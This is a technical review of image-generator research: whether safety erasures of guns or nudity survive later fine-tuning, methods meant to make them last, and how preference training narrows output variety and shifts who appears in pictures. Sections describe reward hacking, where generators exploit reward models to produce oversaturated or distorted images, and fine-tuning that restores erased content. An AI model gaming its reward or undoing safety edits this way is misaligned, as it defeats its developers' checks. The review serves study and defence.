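If the ability to draw guns is still in the weights, later training can bring it back just by weakening whatever steers the model away from them. If the original weights are W₀ and the edit adds E, the edited model has weights W₀ + E. A step of fine-tuning on dog photographs changes these weights by −ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss on those photographs. How much of the edit this step removes depends on the dot product G · E. The step shrinks the edit if the product is positive, leaves the edit unchanged if it is zero, and strengthens the edit if it is negative.

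There is reason to expect a positive overlap, because the original weights W₀ came from long training on ordinary pictures, and an edit that moves the weights away from W₀ usually makes ordinary pictures a little worse. Moving back towards W₀ then lowers the loss on almost any normal photograph, including one of a dog.

Some of the evidence fits this account. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each edited model on ordinary captioned photographs. FID improved in all eleven cases. It improved most, by 217 points, for EraseDiff, which had severely damaged Stable Diffusion 1.4 in Laria and colleagues' tests, and least, by 0.8 points, for MACE, which had done little damage. Part of the gain could come from the models learning the look of the new photographs.

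*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem in a simplified, linear diffusion model. It proves that, in this model, the erased concept inevitably returns to some degree whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap at all with the directions that the erasure suppressed. How much returns also depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, training moves a weight by the slope divided by the curvature. A slope of 0.01 therefore moves it by 0.01 if the curvature is 1, but by 10 if the curvature is 0.001, so even a small overlap can undo much of an edit when the curvature is low. Real generators are not linear, and the proof doesn't give the size of the effect in them.

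Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, followed the process during training. They used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, storing the edit as a LoRA, and then trained a second LoRA only on pictures of Pokémon. The share of images with exposed bodies rose sharply in the early steps, before the pictures had taken on much of the cartoon style. When the team subtracted the second LoRA from the original, unedited model, that model drew less nudity in the examples they show. The second LoRA seems to have learned the reverse of the safety edit along with the cartoon style, which is what a positive overlap would produce.

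Something similar may happen in models with no published edit. When Kim and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on the same Pokémon pictures for 2,000 steps, the share of test images with an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25%, though the training pictures contained no signatures. The test prompts mentioned signatures, but the original model had mostly ignored those mentions. Black Forest Labs hasn't said how it trained the model to behave, so outsiders can't tell whether the new training undid a deliberate correction.

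### Four pictures of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* has the plainest test of whether harmless fine-tuning undoes a safety edit. Li, Xiong and colleagues erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, including their own, SHACE. They then fine-tuned each edited model on four photographs of a particular dog for 200 steps. Afterwards they asked for guns with ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of pictures that CLIP judged to contain one.

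| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| SPM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The paper doesn't state how many prompts these rates are based on. They are all multiples of 0.02, which would fit 50 prompts with one image each. In that case, DreamBooth raised the number of images containing guns from 1 to 12 for ESD, from 0 to 7 for Co-Erasing and from 4 to 5 for UCE. If fine-tuning had no effect, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 and 7 only about 1% of the time. UCE's change of one image is almost no evidence of an effect. Even for ESD, the edit still worked on about three-quarters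 of the prompts after fine-tuning.

Models edited with Forget-Me-Not and SPM also changed little, but those edits hadn't worked well in the first place. The models were already producing guns in more than a fifth of images before fine-tuning.

How well an edit lasts also depends on what it erases. UCE's rate stayed at 0.02 after DreamBooth fine-tuning for Van Gogh's style, but rose from 0.28 to 0.54 for nudity.

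### Closer training data, larger returns

Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures much closer to the erased content than dogs are to guns, though still without the content itself. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The share of images in which a face classifier recognised the erased person rose from 14% to 95% with ESD and from 4% to 39% with MACE, but stayed below 1% with UCE. When they erased cars, ships and birds and then trained on other objects, the rate rose from 19% to 99% with ESD, but only from 2% to 3% with UCE.

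Fine-tuning can undo an edit that looks thorough on release. After erasure with EraseDiff, the model drew the erased objects only 0.2% of the time, but fine-tuning raised that rate to 99.5%.

The team also found erased objects in pictures whose prompts didn't mention them. One model could no longer draw cars but could still draw aeroplanes. After fine-tuning, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car. A test that only uses prompts naming the erased object would miss this.

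Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that similarity matters. They fine-tuned on three sets of cartoon pictures, all checked by hand for nudity. The original model showed exposed bodies in 56.5% of test images, and ESD trained on all weights lowered this to 11.5%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 17.8% with Pokémon pictures and 24.3% with Naruto, a cartoon series about people. It rose to 40.0% with pictures from Danbooru, a fan-art site, which the team chose to be close to the line between safe and unsafe. The sets also differ in style and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate similarity as the cause.

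### Which edits last longest

UCE did well in both studies that tested it on objects. In *SPQR*, Alam and colleagues also ranked it second of eleven after full fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. RECE, which repeats UCE's calculation to catch what the previous round missed, came first. UCE also beat ESD on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.

Only the order of these scores is safe to use. The paper defines robustness as

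R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

where Δ is the rise in harmfulness, on a scale of 0 to 100. A model that doesn't change at all would score 0.5, since exp(0) = 1. The score of 0.149 for Forget-Me-Not, the lowest in that test, would mean a rise of only 1.7 points, and seven of the eleven methods would have become slightly safer. That doesn't fit the paper's own account of frequent breakdowns, so either the formula or the description must be off.

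The ranking also changed with the training data. When the captions were in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, ESD's average score dropped from 0.684 to 0.291 and UCE's from 0.942 to 0.571, while MACE's rose from 0.657 to 0.756. A developer who has tested an edit only against fine-tuning on English captions therefore knows little about how well it will survive fine-tuning on Hindi ones.

UCE lasts even though Lu and colleagues class it as avoidance, which counts against the idea that avoidance is fragile and removal is lasting. The distinction explains how a concept can return without being taught again, but it doesn't predict which edits will fail. Alam and colleagues suggest that UCE lasts because it balances erasing one concept against preserving the others. In terms of the overlap G · E, later training should do little to reverse an edit that barely changes ordinary pictures. Nobody in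 these studies measured that overlap for UCE and ESD, so this is still a guess.

Whether LoRA preserves an edit better than full fine-tuning depends on how the edit was made. *Safety Alignment Backfires* erased nudity by training all the weights. Fine-tuning the edited model with LoRA hardly changed the share of unsafe images (9.2% before, 8.9% after), while full fine-tuning raised it to 13.6%. But when the edit was itself a LoRA, fine-tuning with another LoRA raised the share from 3.9% to 20.0%. In *SPQR*, most methods did better under LoRA, but the LoRA runs were also much shorter, with one to three passes through the data compared with ten to twenty. The nudity results in *Erased but Recoverable* were worse under LoRA, with ESD at 0.57 after LoRA and 0.50 after DreamBooth.

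### Edits designed to last

SHACE, the method in *Erased but Recoverable*, tries to keep the edit out of the parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to restore. A cross-attention layer contains several attention heads, small units that work in parallel and each pass on their own signal. Before erasing anything, Li, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects such as a cat, a backpack and a flower, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. At regular intervals they measured two things for every head. One was whether its output still pointed in the same main directions:

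similarity = ‖U₀ᵀUₛ‖² / r

Here U₀ and Uₛ hold the r main directions of the head's output before training and at step s. The similarity is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if the spaces they span are orthogonal. The other measure was whether the output had become stronger or weaker. Heads that changed little on both measures across all the training runs count as stable.

The team then found that, in models that had been through erasure and fine-tuning, the stable heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. They concluded that an edit stored in stable heads is easily lost because fine-tuning moves those heads back towards their old behaviour. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure and makes the edit in the remaining weights.

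Protecting heads seems to help the erasure survive fine-tuning. After DreamBooth, SHACE's gun rate rose from 0.00 to 0.06, while the same erasure with no heads protected rose from 0.00 to 0.34. If there were 50 prompts, that is 3 guns with protection and 17 without.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Protecting 30 random heads gave 0.04 after DreamBooth, as did protecting the 30 *least* stable ones, so the choice of heads made no difference on this measure. Protecting the stable heads did work better on a harder test, which used prompts designed to get round the edit. It scored 0.16, against 0.42 for random heads and 0.38 for the least stable. But most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning, and the rates then rose by similar amounts (0.06, 0.08 and 0.10). It may be enough to limit how much of the cross-attention the erasure changes at once.

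ResAlign takes a different approach and rehearses the fine-tuning in advance. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, train the edit to minimise

H(θ) + α R(θ) + β [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

H is high when the model is good at predicting harmful pictures, and R measures how far its predictions for harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. In the last term, which is new, θ_FT stands for the weights after a short simulated fine-tuning run, so the bracket measures how much harmful ability comes back.

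To reduce that term, the software has to know how a change in θ would affect θ_FT. Tracing this through every simulated step would take too much memory. The team instead treats θ_FT as the weights that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + (1/2γ) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

This is a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to the starting point. With that approximation, the calculation needs only the final weights, not the intermediate ones. Each simulated run uses a random combination of data, learning rate, number of steps and training method. The whole edit takes about an hour on one data-centre graphics card.

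The team then fine-tuned several edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps on each of two sets of harmless pictures, and counted how many of the images the models produced from test prompts had sexual content. The rate for the unedited model was 36.0%. ESD went from 6.8% to 16.6% after fine-tuning on one set and 22.1% on the other. AdvUnlearn, another erasure method, went from 1.8% to 10.4% and 29.8%. ResAlign went from 0.1% to 1.9% and 6.9%. ResAlign versions of SDXL and two popular community models also stayed below 9%.

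Rehearsal helps much more when it is varied. On the first picture set, the score after fine-tuning was 22.7% without rehearsal and 18.3% with rehearsal on one fixed set-up. Varying the data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9%.

Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of H. If fine-tuning shifts the weights a little in a random direction, the average rise in H is proportional to the trace of H's Hessian, which is the sum of H's curvatures in all directions. Penalising the rise therefore pushes the model towards a flat region, where small shifts do little harm. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't shift the weights at random and tends to move them back towards the original model. Flatness may still help in that case, but the derivation doesn't cover it.

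Kim and colleagues' own remedy is the simplest of these. In the usual order of work, the fine-tuning LoRA trains with the safety LoRA in place and can learn to cancel it. They detach the safety LoRA first, train the new LoRA on the original model, and put both together at the end:

W* = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

Because the new LoRA is trained without the safety edit, it can't learn to undo it. With ESD, exposed bodies appeared in 4.5% of images before fine-tuning. Averaged over the three cartoon sets, that rose to 17.1% after ordinary LoRA training, but only to 6.1% with the detachable version. With SDD, another erasure method, the corresponding averages after fine-tuning were 29.1% and 1.8%. But whoever fine-tunes the model has to have the safety edit as a separate file and remember to put it back. That is realistic for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but less so for a hobbyist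 who downloads a single merged model.

Neither SHACE nor ResAlign can guarantee protection against direct relearning, where the new training images show the erased concept itself. Li, Xiong and colleagues call this an unresolved limit of all erasure methods that change a model's weights. Li, Gu and colleagues think perfect protection may be impossible, because the model can then learn the erased concept like any other new concept.

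### Gender balance and other corrections

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested edits other than erasure, some that correct gender stereotypes and others that change how the model depicts a person or thing. They conclude that edits generally fail to survive fine-tuning, but their results are more mixed.

They used UCE to balance gender for six occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including CEO, housekeeper and farmer, then fine-tuned the model, usually on 1,220 Naruto pictures. In the paper, an imbalance of 0 means equal numbers of men and women, and 1 means everyone is of one gender. For safety, they used UCE to remove unsafe content and had people rate the images from 50 prompts. They also ran every fine-tuning method on the unedited model, which shows the effect of fine-tuning alone.

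| Fine-tuning | Gender imbalance, no edit | Gender imbalance, edited | Unsafe or blocked images of 50, no edit | Unsafe or blocked images of 50, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 | 18 | 9 |
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.61 | 18 | 8 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 18 | 15 |
| DoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 16 | 5 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | not tested | not tested |

In every row, the edited model is still more balanced than the unedited model with the same fine-tuning, so most of the gender correction survived. He et al. count any change in the imbalance score as a loss. The largest "degradation" they report is for teachers after LoRA, where the score fell from 0.53 to 0.24, which is an improvement by their own definition. The average change per occupation was 0.115 for three of the methods and 0.057 for DreamBooth. With 30 images per occupation, two independent samples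 from an unchanged model with an imbalance of 0.55 would differ by about 0.17 on average. The study therefore can't show that fine-tuning weakened the correction, and it is too small to rule out a modest loss.

Stable Diffusion comes with a filter that replaces pictures it judges indecent with a black square, so the table adds the number of blocked images to the number the raters found unsafe. The raters found 2 unsafe images from the edited model and 8 after full fine-tuning, but the filter had blocked 7 of the edited model's images and none after full fine-tuning. The edited model may therefore have made more unsafe images than the raters could see. The combined counts show a clear loss of safety only with LoRA, though they are imperfect because the filter also blocks harmless pictures.

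FLUX.1-schnell produced no black squares, so its result is easier to interpret. The edit cut the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3. Fine-tuning then raised it to 7, reversing about half of the reduction, though these counts are small. The unedited model produced 9 unsafe images after the same training.

Edits to appearance and roles held up better on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ReFACT made these edits by changing the text encoder so that, for example, "telephone" produces a smartphone. The edits still took effect in 82% to 84% of cases after LoRA training and in 75% to 82% after DoRA training.

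The paper recommends LoRA or DreamBooth for keeping an edit and full fine-tuning or DoRA for removing one. The evidence for this advice is weak. The main text puts the LoRA and DoRA weights in the text encoder, but the appendix describes the text encoder as frozen. The appendix also describes a form of DreamBooth that learns one new word and leaves all other weights unchanged. This differs from ordinary DreamBooth, which did ESD the most harm in the gun experiment.

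He and colleagues also point out that fragility could be useful, because ordinary fine-tuning might remove a harmful edit that someone has hidden in a model, such as an added bias. They didn't test any malicious edits, however, and most of the ReFACT edits survived fine-tuning. A user who fine-tunes a suspect model therefore can't assume that doing so has removed a harmful edit.

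## What does training on human preferences do to a model's range of outputs?

Unlike fine-tuning on a single subject, preference training aims to change what a model draws for nearly every prompt. Developers use it to get better-looking pictures that fit the description, and it often works. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that a method called Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, from 63% to 95%. The survey counts over 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. But preference training can also make a model's pictures much more alike, and it may change who appears in them.

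### From choices to scores

Preference training starts with people comparing images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main datasets of these comparisons were collected. For Pick-a-Pic, anonymous visitors to a web app typed prompts and chose the image they liked best. For HPDv2, paid or recruited annotators ranked images from ten generators, and image quality counted for more than fit to the prompt.

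A reward model turns these choices into a score for any new image. PickScore and HPS are both versions of CLIP, further trained on Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 respectively. Such models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which gives each image a score r and sets the probability that someone prefers image A to image B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Two images with equal scores should each win half the time. An image that scores 0.2 higher than another should win 55% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher should win 88%.

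Flow-GRPO then uses the scores to train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and learns from the scores they receive:

1. The generator makes a group of images, for example eight, for one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each image.
3. The software converts each score into an "advantage", (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the generator's weights so that the denoising steps behind above-average images become more likely and those behind below-average images less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can change.
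5. The updated generator makes a new group, and the cycle repeats.

Step 4 requires a probability for each denoising step, but a flow model's steps have none because the starting noise fixes the whole path to the finished picture. Flow-GRPO therefore adds random noise at every step during training and corrects the direction of each step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same.

### The ideal result

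Many preference methods aim, at least in theory, to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p_new ‖ p_base)

Here p_base and p_new are the output distributions of the base model and its derivative, and β sets the price of moving away from the base. The best possible solution is

p_new(x) = p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution p*. Some rearranging turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p_new ‖ p*). The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p_new equals p*.

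Suppose that for some prompt the base model draws daylight scenes 60% of the time and night scenes 40%, and that the reward model scores daylight 0.2 higher. The odds of daylight start at 60/40 = 1.5, and ideal training multiplies them by exp(0.2/β). With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 × 1.22 = 1.83, or about 65% daylight. With β = 0.1, they become 1.5 × 7.39 = 11.1, or about 92% daylight. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.2 means only 55% of people choose daylight when shown both. So even ideal training can turn a slight preference into near-uniform output.

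The ideal optimum only reweights images the base model can already produce. If the base model never produces some kind of image, p_base is zero and so is p_new. Images with equal scores keep their old proportions, so the derivative inherits the base model's tendencies among them. But reweighting can make extremely rare images common. With β = 0.01, a score advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 485 million, so a kind of image that the base model made once in a million tries would make up 99.8% of the output. If the reward model overrates some rare, ugly kind of image, the ideal optimum at a low β will produce it often.

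Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution without training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β log[p_new(x)/p_base(x)] plus a term that is the same for every image with that prompt. When we put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, the extra term cancels, leaving a loss for each pair of a chosen image W and a rejected image L:

loss = −log σ(β log[p_new(W)/p_base(W)] − β log[p_new(L)/p_base(L)])

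A diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, so the image version of DPO uses denoising errors instead. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. Training adds noise to the chosen image and the rejected one, and the new model and a frozen copy of the base model each predict that noise. The loss falls when the new model improves on the base by more for the chosen image than for the rejected one.

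### Why training overshoots

Real training runs can end up far from this optimum. One reason is that developers sometimes leave out the KL penalty. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, dropped it from the Flow-GRPO runs they used for comparison because it slowed the gains in quality so much. They describe what happens without it by sorting images into kinds, where kind k has share wₖ and average reward r̄ₖ:

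dwₖ/dt = wₖ × (r̄ₖ − average reward over all kinds)

Biologists use the same equation for competing species. A kind of image that scores above average becomes more common, which raises the average and pushes more of the other kinds below it. In the example, the odds of daylight after training time t are 1.5 × exp(0.2t), so daylight's share approaches 100% if training never stops. Stopping at time t has the same effect as a penalty with β = 1/t, because the ideal formula then gives the same odds.

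The KL penalty only weakly discourages a loss of variety. KL(p_new ‖ p_base) averages over the new model's images, so it rises steeply when the new model makes images that the base hardly ever made, but only slightly when it stops making images that the base made often. If night scenes are 40% of the base's images, dropping them all adds a penalty of β × log(1/0.6), or about 0.05 at β = 0.1. With the two distributions swapped, as KL(p_base ‖ p_new), the penalty would be infinite.

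Sampling is also a problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the generator learns only from images it currently makes. The ideal solution at β = 0.1 keeps 8% night scenes. If a run overshoots and night scenes fall to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight images will contain one. Without night scenes in the sample, neither the reward nor the penalty gives training a direct signal to bring them back.

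Finally, the exact correction to each denoising step can't be computed in practice, because it depends on an average over every image that could still result. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods differ mainly in how they estimate this correction. Methods that follow the reward model's gradient have a large systematic error at the early, noisy steps. Methods like Flow-GRPO, which use only the reward model's scores, avoid that error, but their estimates become increasingly erratic at the late steps.

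### How much variety disappears

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* has the most useful measurements because it compares the trained models with their base. Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score well on PickScore and measured variety in several ways. DreamSim diversity is the average difference between pictures, as measured by a network that imitates human judgements of similarity. The Vendi score is roughly the number of truly different pictures in a sample. Recall estimates how much of the base model's range the trained model still covers.

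| Version | PickScore reward (rescaled, 0 to 1) | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| CADS (varied sampling, no training) | 0.16 | 0.69 | 75.7 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.44 | 42.6 | 0.13 |
| DRIFT (the team's method) | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

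Ordinary GRPO halved the Vendi score. The KL penalty recovered little of the loss at the strength tested. Stable Diffusion 1.5's Vendi score also fell by about half, from 79.0 to 36.9.

Recall fell even further, from 1.00 to 0.07, but this overstates the loss of variety. A base score of exactly 1.00, with no spread, suggests that the team compared the base model's images with themselves rather than with a second set made from new seeds. CADS, which adds variety during sampling without changing the weights, scored only 0.70, although its images were more varied than the base model's on the other measures. Recall can therefore fall below 1 because the images differ from the base model's, even if they are no less varied. Still, this doesn't explain a recall of 0.07 alongside a halved Vendi score.

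DiverseGRPO includes two measures intended to prevent this loss of variety. The first is a reward bonus for unusual images. The method clusters the N images made for one prompt by DreamSim similarity and adds to each image's reward an amount proportional to √(N/n), where n is the size of its cluster. In a group of 16, an image alone in its cluster gets √16 = 4 units and an image in a cluster of 12 gets about 1.15.

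The second change is that DiverseGRPO penalizes the plain squared distance from the base model's prediction for the first four denoising steps and applies no penalty after that. When Liu, Huang and colleagues made pictures share their first denoising steps and then separate, sharing the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total loss of variety. The standard KL penalty is weak in those early steps because its formula divides by the variance of the added noise, which is largest at the start.

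The DiverseGRPO paper compares its method with Flow-GRPO at similar image quality. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with PickScore, DreamSim diversity rose from 0.128 to 0.152, or about 19%. It rose by about 14% in two other set-ups, one of them on FLUX.1-dev. FID between the base model and the PickScore-trained derivative of Stable Diffusion fell from 56.2 to 43.1, so the derivative had moved less far from its base. But the comparison used Flow-GRPO without its KL term and left out the base model's own diversity. The later table includes the base model, and there DiverseGRPO is still much closer to ordinary GRPO than to the base.

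DiverseGRPO's advantage also depends on the reward. When Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with HPSv2 as the reward instead, DiverseGRPO had a Vendi score of 31.5, below ordinary GRPO's 33.8. Their own method, DRIFT, reached 39.0. DRIFT also gives a bonus for variety. During training, it adds random noise to the encoded prompt, generates twice as many images as needed, and leaves out those far from the rest.

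All these results come from reinforcement learning, where the generator learns from its own changing output. DPO usually trains the model on a fixed set of pairs, which can still include night scenes after the model has stopped drawing them. DPO may therefore reduce variety at a different rate, which these experiments don't measure.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

A reward model only approximates human taste, so training can teach a generator to produce images that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. This is called reward hacking. The quality of the images a generator favors matters more as its range of outputs narrows.

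In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO to raise its HPSv2 score. The score kept rising, but around step 160 image quality collapsed and the colours became badly oversaturated. Training with another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark instead.

Checking with a second reward model may not reveal the problem. In the team's main comparison, the HPSv2-trained model scored slightly higher than its base model on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, none of which it had trained on. But it followed prompts less well, meeting 58.8% of the requirements in a benchmark of 600 detailed prompts, compared with 61.3% for the base model, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

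Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the hacking to the division by the standard deviation in step 3. If four nearly identical images score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for four very different images that score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Tiny errors in the reward model can then change the weights as much as real differences in quality. To fix this, the team has a different kind of reward model compare the images in pairs, and uses each image's share of wins as its reward.

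The remedy raised the benchmark score to 69.5% and avoided the oversaturation. The explanation is less convincing, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. If the four images have a clear ranking, their win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image with an extreme raw score can have an advantage of up to 2.65, while with win rates an image that wins every comparison gets 1.53. That may be part of why the method works, and DRIFT also gained both variety and reward by leaving outliers out. Pref-GRPO's pairwise reward model matters too. When the team kept UnifiedReward and only converted its scores into win rates, the darkening eased considerably, but the benchmark score rose only from 63.6% to 64.3%.

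In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (January 2026) compared hacking across different kinds of reward. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence, so the results may not carry over fully to diffusion models. The rewards included an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether image and prompt match, HPS, and HPS combined with the detector.

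Each reward improved the scores most similar to it but lowered others. HPS training produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and made the model worse at including the right objects. Training with the detector or the language model produced simple pictures centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated. Under every reward, the model drew physically impossible things, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merging with a bear's head.

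To test whether the reward models could detect such faults, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one faulty one. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 133. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, which makes sense because a warped racket can still be recognised as a racket.

Hong and colleagues then gave a vision-language model instructions for spotting faults, which they had refined automatically using about 200 example images. This new reward picked the clean image in 161 pairs. Adding it to HPS training raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Before HPS training, Janus-Pro had scored 0.36 for realism, so training on HPS alone had made the pictures more realistic overall by this measure, even though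 it also led to reward hacking.

### Who appears in the pictures

A reward model can also score images of some groups of people higher than images of others. Suppose 20% of the doctors a base model draws are Black, and the reward model scores them 0.2 lower than the others. By the formula, ideal training with β = 0.1 would cut their share to about 3%.

In *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026), Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for such gaps by scoring sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

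The team also tested the effect of pushing an image towards a higher reward score. Their method, ReNO, leaves the generator's weights unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the starting noise of one picture to raise that score. They applied it to three generators that make a picture in a single step, including SDXL-Turbo.

With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier flagged as at least mildly sexual rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The prompts were innocuous, such as a person holding a mobile phone.

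To test the effect on race, the team first searched for starting noise that made a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", produce a person of a particular race and gender. They then optimised that noise for reward. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled the person as White in more than 80% of the images that had originally shown a Black person. Nearly all the images that had originally shown a White person still did.

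This may be partly because the search had found unusual starting noise, and any change to it might return the picture to the generator's usual output, which is often a White person. But the direction of the reward also matters, because the non-White subjects mostly kept their race when the team reversed the optimisation to *lower* the reward. The classifier and HPS are both based on CLIP, which might exaggerate the effect for HPS, but the result was similar for ImageReward, which builds on a different network.

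These experiments optimised the noise of individual images without changing any model's weights. They show that raising the reward can sexualise a subject or change their apparent race, and that the generators could already make such pictures, but not how often a generator trained on the same reward would make them. ReNO leaves the generator's output distribution unchanged, whereas training the weights shifts it by an amount that depends on the prompts, the length of training and β. The figures of 19 points and 80% are therefore evidence of bias in the reward models, but they don't estimate how much a generator's outputs would change if it were trained on those rewards.

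The closest direct test of training a model's weights on human preferences used video generators. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared two video generators with derivatives trained on human-preference rewards, including versions of the Human Preference Score (HPS). They generated ten videos for each prompt, and the prompts described 42 activities, such as baking and fishing. Three vision-language models labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of the main person in each video.

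When prompts gave an ethnic group but no gender, the derivatives showed a larger share of men than their base models. The share rose from about 74% in ModelScope to 76% in its derivative InstructVideo, and from about 88% in VideoCrafter-2 to 92% in its derivative T2V-Turbo. The second rise is clearer, but it could come from preference training or distillation, because T2V-Turbo is also a distilled few-step model and distillation can reduce variety by itself.

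The results for ethnicity are weaker than they look. When the prompts mentioned only "a person", the probability that two videos of the same activity showed people from different ethnic groups fell from 0.054 to 0.027 in the first pair and from 0.125 to 0.112 in the second. But the published shares for the first pair imply that only about 13 of ModelScope's 420 videos showed someone who wasn't White, compared with 7 of InstructVideo's, and chance could easily produce that difference.

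For the second pair, Cai and colleagues report that the over-representation of White people fell from 0.69 in VideoCrafter-2 to 0.64 in T2V-Turbo. Each score measures how far a group's share is from an equal share. The shares in each model add up to 100% only if an equal share is a fifth for VideoCrafter-2 and a quarter for T2V-Turbo. If so, about 89% of the people in both models' output were White.

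Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the reward matters. The team trained one distilled video model with several reward models, and the gender balance of its videos shifted systematically according to which gender the reward model favoured. The underlying human choices also differed between datasets. When comparing a picture of a man with one of a woman, HPDv2's annotators more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic's annotators more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. We therefore can't predict the direction of a gender shift just from knowing that a model has had preference training.

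Preference training can also make a model's outputs more balanced if the preferred images are balanced. Wang, Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of 40 occupations, they made a preferred group of six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races. The rejected images were the model's own outputs. They tested the trained model on ten other occupations and measured diversity as the probability that two random images fall into different categories. The maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

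| Training | Gender diversity | Race diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO on single pairs | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| DPO on groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

A 94 to 6 gender split has an index of about 0.11, and a 77 to 23 split has an index of about 0.35. Most of the gain seems to come from the balanced images, since supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected images, did slightly better than ordinary DPO.

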